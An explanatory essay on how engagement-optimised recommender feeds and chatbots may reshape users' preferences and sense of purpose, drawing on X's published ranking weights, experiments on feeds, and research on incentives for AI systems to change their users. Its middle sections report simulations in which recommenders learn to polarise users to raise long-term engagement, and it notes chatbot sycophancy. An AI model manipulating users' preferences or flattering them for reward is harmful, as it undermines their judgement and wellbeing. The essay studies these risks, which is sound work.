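# How engagement-optimised AI systems affect users' sense of purpose and meaning, and when that influence is manipulation

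## What engagement optimisation is, and what purpose and meaning are

Engagement optimisation means training or tuning software so that people use it more. Companies measure use through clicks, watch time, messages sent, session length and return visits. The social media feed is the standard example, and a company can tune a chatbot the same way. What keeps a person using a system may also change what that person wants, values and finds meaningful. Finding out whether it does mostly requires experiments. Philosophers and, increasingly, lawyers consider whether the change amounts to manipulation, which roughly means influence that wrongs a person or bypasses their own judgement.

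Petra, an invented user, is 43 and does the books for a plumbing firm. In January she sings in an amateur choir two evenings a week, is halfway through an accountancy qualification, and describes herself on X as "bookkeeper, alto, mum". She looks at her feed on the bus. In the spring her younger son leaves home, and she starts looking at it after dinner as well. She replies to a few posts about the town's drinking water, and the feed shows her more. In June she asks a chatbot to help her read the water company's published test results, and she finds she enjoys talking to it late at night. By December she has left the choir and let the qualification lapse. She spends most evenings on a pattern she believes she alone has found in the test results. Her X profile now reads "independent researcher". She would sincerely say that she has never had a clearer sense of purpose.

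That story doesn't show whether the pattern is real or what caused the change. Her son's leaving might have been enough by itself.

### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees. Unlike a search engine, it can suggest things to someone who has not asked for anything (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*). X's "For You" feed is a convenient example because X publishes much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) divides the system's work into four stages. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts the user does not. It then scores each post by how the user is likely to engage with it. Next, it filters out posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that carry a safety flag.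 Finally, it arranges the remaining posts among advertisements.

The scoring stage is where engagement comes in. According to the description that X (2026) published with the code, a neural network adapted from the company's Grok chatbot model reads the user's engagement history and estimates the probability of each thing the user might do with a post: like it, reply, repost it, linger on it, follow its author, block its author, report it. The score is then a weighted sum:

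score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that this particular viewer takes action i, and wᵢ is a weight that the company sets. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth.

In August 2026 X published the weights themselves, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like") (Antipov, 2026) lists them. The table uses five of them, with made-up probabilities, to compare two posts competing for a place in Petra's feed. One is a rehearsal recording from her choir's account, which she follows, and the other is a stranger's post accusing the water company of hiding test results.

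| Predicted action | Weight | Choir post: probability | Choir post: contribution | Water post: probability | Water post: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.04 | 0.200 | 0.12 | 0.600 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.400 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.002 | −0.086 | 0.006 | −0.259 |
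| **Sum** | | | **0.304** | | **0.841** |

X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account, which lowers the water post's score to 0.631. That is still twice the score of the choir's post, even though Petra is three times as likely to like the choir's. The water post scores higher because of the chance that she will argue in the replies or copy the link and send it to somebody.

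A small change can reverse this order. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of the August code, reports that X adds 15 to the reply weight for an original post between two accounts that follow each other. If the choir's account follows Petra back, the reply term for its rehearsal recording rises from 0.20 to 0.80 and the recording's total rises to 0.904, which puts it above the water post. Petra's predicted behaviour is the same in both cases, so the order changes only because X values a reply more highly.

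That opinion changes often. The reply weight was 13.5 in the version that X released in 2023, as Li and Gao note, and 5 in August 2026. A user who follows the code's updates, Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports that by December 2026 a like had risen to 0.708 and "not interested" had gone to −55.72. (With those two changes, and without the bonus for mutual followers, Petra's posts score 0.341 and 0.590, so the water post still wins.)

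The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will react to a post in particular ways, not the counts of reactions the post has already received. A report has a weight of −234 and a like has 0.5, but this doesn't mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as people began saying after the August release. Antipov explains that a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so it needs a huge weight to affect the score at all.

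It is harder to tell how closely the published code matches the real feed. Bekavac and Mayer examined X's earlier 2025 release and found 13 places where the running system depended on models, services, label lists or settings that the release did not contain. The August release supplied many of the missing numbers, but outsiders still cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

### How a chatbot learns from approval, and what tuning for retention adds

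A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that has learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, then train a second model to predict those picks. The second model's predictions provide the reward for reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward. The chatbot becomes more likely to give answers that the second model expects people to like. However, people can approve of an answer because it is correct or because it is flattering, and their ratings don't show which.

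A company optimises a chatbot for engagement when, for example, it gives half its users one version and half another, then keeps the version that brings more people back a month later. It can run the same test on the hidden instructions that set the chatbot's personality. It can also build usage into the training reward, so that longer conversations score higher. The commercial reason, at least for products that charge by the month, is that subscription services have to retain their users, as Stray and colleagues observe.

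A feed selects from what other people have written, while a chatbot writes its replies for one reader. But the two technologies are converging. X's ranking model is derived from a chatbot, and Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta is merging language models with the recommender systems behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

Both kinds of system operate at great scale, but it is hard to count the users who matter here. Among feeds, X has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, the threshold above which the Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms. Companion chatbots, which are conversational AI used for friendship, romance or emotional support, are harder to count. Some, such as Replika and Character.AI, are built for that purpose, but people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as companions, which is why *AI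 Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". (That report came out of a workshop that Stanford organised with Anthropic, which makes Claude.) Counting companion-app accounts would miss Petra, who only ever opened a general assistant to ask about water tests, while counting everyone who uses a general assistant would include millions of people who only want help with a spreadsheet.

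### Preference, value, purpose and meaning

"It changed what she wants" could mean several things, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

A preference is what a person would choose among the options at hand. It may be brief and shallow. For example, when Petra is tired one Tuesday, she would rather read about the water company than listen to a rehearsal. A preference shift is any change in her preferences over time, whatever caused it. A value is a lasting principle by which she judges many different choices. Stray and colleagues borrow a looser definition, "what a person or group of people consider important in life".

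Engagement records people's preferences at best, and sometimes not even those, because people reply angrily to posts they would rather not have seen. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users on 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism, and compared the posts in each person's "Following" feed with those X's algorithm had picked for that person. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts at odds with the user's stated values than posts in line with them. This finding concerns which posts users were shown, and leaves open whether seeing them changed anyone's values.

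The study also gives some support to Li and Gao's classification of replies as slow, thoughtful engagement and likes as quick reactions. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of all replies, retweets and quotes on a tweet linking to a low-credibility source, and 46.4% on one linking to a high-credibility source. Writing a reply takes more effort than liking a tweet, but people also put effort into quarrels, and a high reply weight rewards those equally.

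A purpose is a long-term aim that organises a person's goals and gives them direction. It can change while the person's values stay the same. Petra believed in January that public bodies should be honest with people, and she still believes it in December, so a survey of her values might show no change. But she has now arranged her life around one application of that principle, giving it priority over the choir and the qualification.

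Meaning in life is broader than purpose. Psychologists generally use the phrase to cover three things, which Martela and Steger's *The three meanings of meaning in life* separates: coherence, the sense that one's life is comprehensible; purpose, the sense of having core goals, aims and a direction; and significance, the sense that one's life has inherent value and is worth living. Somebody newly retired, for example, may find life comprehensible and worth living but have no particular aim. Petra might have been short of all three in the weeks after her son left. By December the water project was providing them all, because it explained things that had puzzled her, gave her something to do after dinner, and seemed to matter to the whole town. A study that reports a single score for "meaning" could miss such differences, because a rise in one part can hide a fall in another.

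### When a life feels meaningful and may not be

All three parts of the psychologists' account are senses of something, and a sense can be mistaken. The philosopher Susan Wolf allows for this in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007), where she writes that "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person has to love something, the thing has to be worth loving, and the person has to act on that love, not just admire the thing from a distance. A man who lives to make handwritten copies of *War and Peace* meets the first condition and arguably the third, but Wolf thinks his life is still missing something.

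The main argument for this uses the example of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever. Another philosopher, Richard Taylor, imagined the gods taking pity on him and putting a substance in his veins that makes him love stone-rolling above everything else. Taylor thought this would turn a wretched existence into an excellent one. Wolf doubts it, and not only because the task is pointless. She argues that finding an activity fulfilling involves seeing it as good in some way that doesn't depend on oneself. Eating a ripe peach, for example, is enjoyable but not fulfilling. So the happy Sisyphus either sees something in stone-rolling that isn't there or can no longer notice how dull and futile it is. Either way, he feels fulfilled but is worse off than before in at least one respect.

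Petra's pattern might be real, because the water company has been missing a contaminant, or it might appear only because the company switched laboratories in March and the new one rounds its figures differently. Her evenings, excitement and sense of direction would be the same in both cases. So would her score on any questionnaire about how her life seems to her, and a psychologist using the three-part account would rightly record the same high sense of meaning. On Wolf's account, Petra has found meaning in the project only if the pattern is real. It doesn't matter that nobody believes her, since Wolf allows that a scientist whose research no one approves of can be sustained by the thought that the work is good. The two accounts concern different questions, so an engagement-optimised system could improve a person's life according to one while damaging it according to the other.

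Wolf argues that people who want a meaningful life want their life to be a certain way, and that feeling this want is satisfied doesn't satisfy it, just as feeling that one is not alone doesn't make it true. The 2007 lecture isn't about chatbots, but its point about company is uncomfortable to apply to Petra's conversations at eleven at night.

An obvious difficulty with Wolf's account is that somebody must say which projects are worth loving. Wolf offers no theory of objective value and no foolproof procedure for finding it, and admits that people are uneasy about judging other people's lives negatively. Evers (2017) argues in *Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value* that the supposed counterexamples to a purely subjective view do not justify requiring objective value.

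For the second Petra, though, we can set aside much of that dispute. She wants to have found a contaminant, not just to feel that she has, so if there is none, her project has failed by her own standard, whatever anyone thinks about objective value. The dispute matters more for someone who scrolls for six hours every evening, knows exactly what that amounts to, and would not change it. That person is making no factual mistake, so to say that their life lacks something, we need Wolf's contested premise that some things are worth loving and others are not.

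## Why training for engagement can reward changing what users want

Training can reward a system for changing its users even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a company trains Petra's feed by reinforcement learning, and the reward is the number of posts she engages with over the next three months. In January that number is hard to raise, because her choir posts only about one recording a week and the feed can't easily predict whether she will prefer singing, tax tips or other people's children on a given evening. The number can rise if the feed finds posts that better suit the interests she has in January, but also if she becomes easier to engage, for example by developing one consuming interest that strangers post about all day.

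A reply from Petra adds the same amount to the reward whether or not her interests have changed. So if people who are shown angry local news in March tend to reply more in May, reinforcement learning will strengthen the habit of showing it, whether those people always liked local news or acquired the taste in April. This can happen even if the software has no representation of Petra's interests and no plan to alter them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) uses the word "incentive" in this sense, without implying anything about anyone's motives. An incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour increases the reward that the system receives during training.

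*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave an early statement of the problem in terms of prediction. A system judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. For a news feed, the paper calls changing the users a form of cheating, since the designers wanted better predictions, but the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

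### A model in which the person can change

Models of reinforcement learning usually have a fixed reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the system might do in each situation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let that function change, and let the system's own actions change it. Their model, a "dynamic reward Markov decision process", has five parts:

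- The state, s, is the situation outside the person, such as which posts are available.
- The cognitive state, θ, is whatever in the person affects how they judge the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
- The action, a, is what the system does at one step.
- The transition function gives the probability of each next state and each next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action. This is where the system's influence on the person comes in.
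- The reward functions, R_θ, give the score that a person in cognitive state θ would put on an action. There is one for each θ.

θ is defined broadly enough to include both a passing mood and a purpose held for years. The model therefore covers a change like Petra's, but doesn't distinguish it from a change in what she wants to watch.

With a fixed reward function, training just adds up the reward. Once the function can change, somebody has to decide which version of the person does the scoring. One option is to score each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, which Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward objective:

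U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

H is the horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up reward. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this objective, because a click at step t reflects the person's preferences at step t. The correspondence is only approximate, since engagement is an imperfect measure of preference.

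### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob, an invented user, has no taste for conspiracy theories and doesn't want to see any. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or does nothing, which returns him to his old self or leaves him there. The payoffs depend on which Bob is judging:

| Who is judging | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
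|---|---|---|
| Bob as he started | −100 | +10 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

If the system shows Bob conspiracy content at every step for ten steps, the original Bob scores the first step at −100. By the second step he has changed, and he scores each of the remaining nine at +100, for a total of 800. If the system does nothing throughout, the original Bob scores each of the ten steps at +10, for a total of 100. The best policy under the real-time objective is therefore to change Bob immediately and keep showing him conspiracy content at every step.

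For a horizon of H steps, converting Bob earns 100(H − 1) − 100 and leaving him alone earns 10H:

| Horizon | Convert Bob | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

The best policy changes when the horizon grows from two steps to three because converting Bob lowers the system's reward once and raises it at every later step. It rises because the converted Bob is easier to please. The system can earn at most 100 a step from him, compared with 10 from the original Bob. If the converted Bob liked conspiracy content only as much as the original Bob likes being left alone, the system would never make up the initial loss of 100, however long the horizon.

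Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two cognitive states and a change that the person can't reverse. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough. This holds for any finite initial loss of reward, because a longer horizon spreads the loss over more steps.

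Even if the numbers are right, concluding that Bob is 700 points better off as a conspiracy theorist assumes that we can add the scores of the original Bob and the converted Bob on the same scale, which philosophers dispute. Letting the original Bob multiply his objection by the number of steps doesn't help, because the converted Bob could multiply his enthusiasm in the same way, and each could keep raising his score indefinitely.

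The model is also not enough to show that the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues apply the same payoffs to an example in which an AI personal trainer nudges Diana to work out while she is tired and scrolling on the couch. She hates the first nudge, but once she has some energy she wants more of them. Many people would approve of that system, though it is mathematically identical to Bob's.

### Scoring by the preferences Bob started with

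An obvious repair is to let only the original Bob do the scoring. The initial reward objective replaces θₜ with θ₀, the person's cognitive state at the start:

U_IR = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

Ten steps of conspiracy content now score −1,000 and ten steps of nothing score 100, so the system leaves Bob alone. But suppose it first meets him after a bad year on some other website, when he is already a conspiracy theorist. Now showing him the content scores 1,000 and doing nothing scores −1,000. The system keeps him as he is, and if he somehow starts to recover, the best policy is to push him back, because his new wishes don't count. (Real-time scoring would also keep him there, by 1,000 to −10.)

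Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again every few months might not free him from it, since the converted Bob would say he is happy as he is. They also consider a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If it optimises for those wishes, it may go on encouraging the patterns after Charlie would otherwise have begun to question them. Scoring the chatbot by Charlie's initial wishes doesn't guarantee that he stays the same either, because satisfying a person's wishes can change the person. For example, an aspiring poet may become a poet with an assistant's help and hate it. The paper compares eight objectives and finds a drawback in each.

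### How far ahead the training looks

Bob is safe at a horizon of one or two steps, and keeping horizons short does rule out some kinds of influence. If training counts only ten steps of reward, a strategy that takes fifty steps to work can't gain any, and a strategy that greatly reduces reward at first may not have time to make up the loss.

However, a short horizon also leaves out harms that appear later. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes people trust the feed less over time, so a system trained only on immediate clicks will serve it, while training on a longer horizon can discourage it. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They worry that the change could also result in systems that form addictive habits in users, since those habits take longer to build.

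Lengthening or shortening the horizon over which a system maximises reward may not reliably remove its incentive to influence users. In one constructed example, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step, while influencing the person gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence gives more total reward than doing nothing for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and less for shorter or longer ones.

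### Feedback loops without any planning

A system can also change people's preferences even when it is rewarded only for the next click. X's published formula, for example, scores each post only on the viewer's likely reactions to it. But each reply Petra writes about the water supply can raise the score of the next post on that subject, so she sees more of these posts and has more chances to reply. If seeing them also makes her more interested, her preferences change, even though the formula doesn't reward that change.

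Krueger and colleagues distinguish two changes that a loop like this can produce. It can change who uses the product. An outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away, which can look like better performance because the people who remain click more. It can also change what a given person is interested in. For instance, seeing a fake news story once makes people judge it more accurate later, and so presumably more interesting. Average engagement could rise in either case, so a company that looks only at the average can't tell whether it has changed its users' interests or replaced its users.

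Their experiments examine a less obvious way that long-term incentives can arise. They added an outer loop to learners that train only on immediate results. The loop runs many copies in parallel, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, and makes small random changes to the settings. Although each learner still trains only on the present step, the outer loop selects among learners after many steps, so it can favour those whose earlier actions made later steps easier.

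In the simplest test, a program has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable, and therefore easier to predict, on the next round. Programs didn't learn to do this under ordinary training, but they often did when the outer loop was added. In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built the possibility of drift into that simulation, so the outer loop increased the drift but didn't introduce it. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

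When a company tests versions of a product and keeps the one that brings the most people back after a month, the test works much like an outer loop. Each version may rank posts purely by predicted clicks, but the company chooses among versions based on their effects over a month.

### A simulated feed that learned to polarise its users

In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning might learn to alter people's interests and beliefs over time. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) formally defined this concern and tested it on simulated users. They use "user tampering" to mean a recommender manipulating a person's opinions through its suggestions as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement.

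Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a probability of clicking on posts from each source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts at 0.4 for left-wing posts and 0.1 for the other two. Being shown posts from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a probability of 0.75. This is the simulation's only rule about influence, and Kasirzadeh and Evans based it loosely on research into real social media users. The recommender has no access to the probabilities, only to the number of posts it has shown from each source and the number the user has clicked.

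If a feed started with an accurate model of this user's tastes and didn't change them, showing her 30 left-wing posts would produce an expected 12 clicks. With her click probability at its ceiling of 0.75, 16 posts would produce the same expected number. The feed could therefore gain clicks overall by using a few recommendations to make her angry.

The trained recommender did roughly that. For about the first quarter of the session, it tested left-wing users with centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half mainly left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. Right-wing users got the reverse. Centrists, whom the recommender had no way to polarise, got posts that matched their original tastes. The recommender used the same strategy on simulated users it had not been trained on.

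Polarising users gained the system little extra reward. A crude alternative, which picked sources at random for ten recommendations and then kept recommending whichever had done best, earned similar rewards. Yet the system learned to polarise users every time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training. This is some evidence that even a small incentive can shape what a system learns. However, they deliberately chose an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, and an industrial system has no such guarantee.

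They also considered rewarding a recommender for the engagement that a model of the user's original preferences predicts, whatever the user actually does. This removes the gain from polarising people, but it brings back a version of Bob's lock-in. Someone who becomes interested in politics for their own reasons would keep getting the posts that suited them before.

### When assistants and their users change together

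*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, July 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a simulation to extend the lock-in problem to personal assistants that keep learning about their users. The simulation represents each user's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space. The assistant estimates this point from a moving average of the user's past values, so its estimate is always slightly out of date. Meanwhile, the values that would serve the user best keep drifting as the world changes. At every step, the user learns a little from the world, and their values also move a little towards the assistant's estimate.

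For one user and a steady drift, the distance by which the user ends up trailing the world has a simple formula:

lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here v is how far the world moves per step, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate, and w is how fast the user learns from the world. With the default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the assistant's pull doubles the lag from 20 times v to 40 times v.

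The user gets little warning of this. In the model, people rely on an assistant less when its estimate of their values is wrong, but the gap between user and estimate settles at v/λ, which is 10 times v however strong the pull is. Doubling α would raise the lag to 60 times v and leave the gap unchanged. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", in which the assistant seems to understand the user well while both fall behind. In their model, sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, makes the trap harder to escape by hiding part of the remaining gap.

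The simulation assumes a pull on users, and the strength of that pull is a chosen setting, not an estimate from real people. The model also treats distance from the prevailing norms as a loss, so a person who rightly resists a bad norm counts as badly adapted, although the paper acknowledges that resistance is sometimes a moral necessity. The simulated assistants are not rewarded for engagement. They hold people back by continuing to reflect who those people used to be, much like the system that scores everything by Bob's first preferences. An assistant trained for engagement might add a pull towards whatever keeps the user talking, which the simulation leaves out.

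### From an incentive to a deployed system

All of these results come from mathematics and simulated users, and none shows that a deployed system has changed anybody's preferences, let alone their sense of purpose. Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the score, revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick it up, and pursued if the learner actually does it. Kasirzadeh and Evans similarly distinguish between tampering that a recommender could learn and tampering that it has learned.

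A real system might never learn to change what users want. The simulated recommender had only three sources to choose from, and the results appeared within 30 steps. A real feed chooses among an enormous number of posts, and the effect of any one of them on what Petra wants in three months is tiny compared with the effect of her son leaving home. Showing her slightly better posts tonight may be a much easier way to raise the reward, so the system might learn only to do that. However, a large platform has far more data than any simulation, which makes faint effects easier to detect.

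Platforms have trained commercial systems for long-term engagement, the kind of objective used in the models. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Facebook's own papers from 2018 and 2020 as signs that the company had begun to build reinforcement learning into its products. YouTube presented its work on reinforcement learning for recommendations in a 2019 talk, and Carroll and colleagues describe its test of using longer horizons to counter clickbait as successful. They also cite a 2023 paper on using reinforcement learning to improve user retention in a short-video app "at billion scale", which means rewarding the system when people come back. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024, it was still an open empirical question whether real recommenders had learned harmful long-term strategies from this kind of objective.

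## What recommender feeds do to users' values and goals

The simulated recommenders learned to change users, but people may also change what they care about while using a feed that has never learned to do this. This could happen in at least four ways, and each needs a different test.

- A feed keeps selecting some kinds of post over others, and people grow interested in what they see. To test this, researchers would assign people to different rankings at random and measure what they care about before and after.
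- Likes, follower counts and streaks (unbroken runs of daily use) give people a score to aim at. Researchers could hide the score from some users at random and see whether those users start making, and admiring, different things.
- Time on the feed comes out of other pursuits, which then fade. Researchers would have to take people off the feed and find out whether they went back to the choir.
- Other users show how they live, and somebody decides to live that way. An experiment would need to vary which lives people saw and then follow their plans for years.

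Most of the large experiments concern repeated selection, and they measure opinions, moods and reactions to posts far more often than lasting goals.

### What the ranking selects

What people engage with can differ from what they say they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two for 806 Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet.

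Overall, people wanted to see the algorithm's picks slightly more than the tweets in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations, and the picks left them slightly happier. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average, so 0.06 is a very small difference.) But they wanted the algorithm's political picks less than the political tweets in the chronological set, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political picks were much angrier and left people feeling worse about their political opponents. People were reacting to single tweets, so these results show a gap between engagement and stated preferences, not a change in anyone's preferences.

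Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the best experiment so far on whether feeds change users' values and goals, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Among the roughly one quarter of participants who had been using the chronological feed beforehand, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switch had no significant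 effect on which party people identified with, how hostile they felt towards the other party, or their wellbeing.

Switching the algorithm off for people who had already been using it had no comparable effect on their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithm had led some people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. If someone switched Petra to a chronological feed in December, she would still see posts from the water campaigners she had followed since June.

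*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, a modelling study from October 2026, estimates that without algorithmic curation people engage less but spread their engagement more evenly over the accounts they already follow. A user who follows her choir, for example, might see more of its posts.

The asymmetry changes how we should read some earlier null results. In 2020, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and detected no change in political attitudes. That experiment tested whether removing an algorithm reverses its influence, not whether the algorithm had any. However, the people whose opinions moved on X had earlier opted out of the default feed, so they may respond to algorithms differently from other users.

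Opinions about a criminal investigation are also very different from values, and even more different from a purpose. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly, while deeper political identities take longer than a few weeks to change. That may be right, but the experiment would have given the same result if those identities never changed.

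In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings of Facebook, Reddit and X feeds against a control group. The test included 9,386 desktop users and ran for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The rankings made changes such as promoting compassionate posts or adding news from credible outlets. Across the five rankings combined, hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. This measure included the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one, which narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news.

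These changes in attitudes are small, though an earlier ten-day experiment on X by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found a similar narrowing of 2.1 points. The new rankings also made people's reported experience of the platforms slightly worse. Stray and colleagues suggest that some of the rankings may have pushed out posts in the ordinary feed that users found valuable. People spent about 20 seconds a day longer on X with the new rankings, so the company's own ranking evidently did not maximise the time they spent there.

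Later studies cited by Milli and colleagues cast some doubt on the popular worry that YouTube recommendations lead people step by step to extreme videos. People in these studies often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were looking for them. In experiments published in 2025, Liu and colleagues found that short exposure to recommendations that narrow what people see had limited effects on polarisation. These lab results may not hold over years of ordinary viewing.

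### Ranking by stated preferences and values

If engagement is a poor guide to what people want, a platform could ask them. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-ranking each person's tweets according to whether the person had said, of each one, that they wanted to see tweets like it. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained about as much hostility towards those opponents as Twitter's feed did. A real platform might do better, because the study had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and there may have been few civil ones from the other side.

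In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) re-ranked people's X feeds by the values the posts expressed. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. A language model scored each post for these values, and the system moved posts up or down according to the weight on each value.

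In the first experiment, 141 people compared X's ranking of their own feed with a ranking based on one of their most important values, without knowing which was which. They identified the value-based feed 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some values were much easier to recognise than others. People identified the feed 89.7% of the time when it was ranked by caring, but only 47.1% of the time when it was ranked by "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting other people. In a second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set the weights themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved several.

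The value-based order was almost unrelated to X's order. Agreement between the two averaged 0.06, on a measure where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

This shows that a feed can reflect people's values in a way they recognise, but nobody used one long enough to show whether it would protect those values or change them. Such a feed might not have helped Petra. She really does value honesty in public bodies, and a feed that promoted that value could well have shown her more about the water company and less of the choir.

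### Likes, streaks and value capture

Marek, another invented user, photographs the canal near his flat. He can't easily say what he is after, but it has to do with weather and noticing things that other people walk past. A picture of fog that he is proud of gets 30 likes, while a sunset he took on the way home gets 900. He wants more people to see his work, so he starts going out to photograph sunsets. Two years later he stays in bed when it's foggy because pictures of fog get few likes.

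The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this "value capture". According to Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, it happens when three conditions hold:

1. Someone has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, as Marek's are.
2. Their surroundings offer an explicit version of a value, typically simplified, standardised or turned into a number. For Marek this is the like count.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. Marek now uses likes to decide when to go out, what to photograph and which pictures to keep.

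Marek might come to say that photography is about getting likes, which would be wholesale capture. Nguyen suspects that another form is just as common, in which people describe their values as they always did but use the metric to decide how to apply them. In this form, Marek still says he loves noticing things, but when asked for his ten best photographs, he sorts them by likes. His answers to a survey about his values would be the same as before.

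A person can use a metric without capture. Marek could watch his likes for a month to learn which pictures work on a small screen, ask himself whether he was enjoying photography more, and stop looking at the count if he wasn't. He would still be using his own richer sense of what he wants to decide whether the count was useful.

Nguyen's main argument against capture is that people can't adjust a captured goal to suit themselves. People find out what suits them by living with a goal for a while and noticing how it goes. Nguyen took up rock climbing and was miserable when aiming at harder and harder grades, but enjoyed it when aiming at elegant movement instead. Marek's boredom at his fortieth sunset similarly suggests that his goal doesn't suit him. But the like count doesn't reflect his boredom, and he can't change what it measures, so he can only accept or reject it as a goal.

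Leaving it is hard because a score is so clear. It tells Marek at once how he is doing, and it needs no explaining to his sister, whereas the fog does. Nguyen compares this to the relief of playing a game, where for an hour everybody knows exactly what counts as winning. (If Marek posts on X, he has also picked a number that matters little to the company, whose formula gives replies far more weight.)

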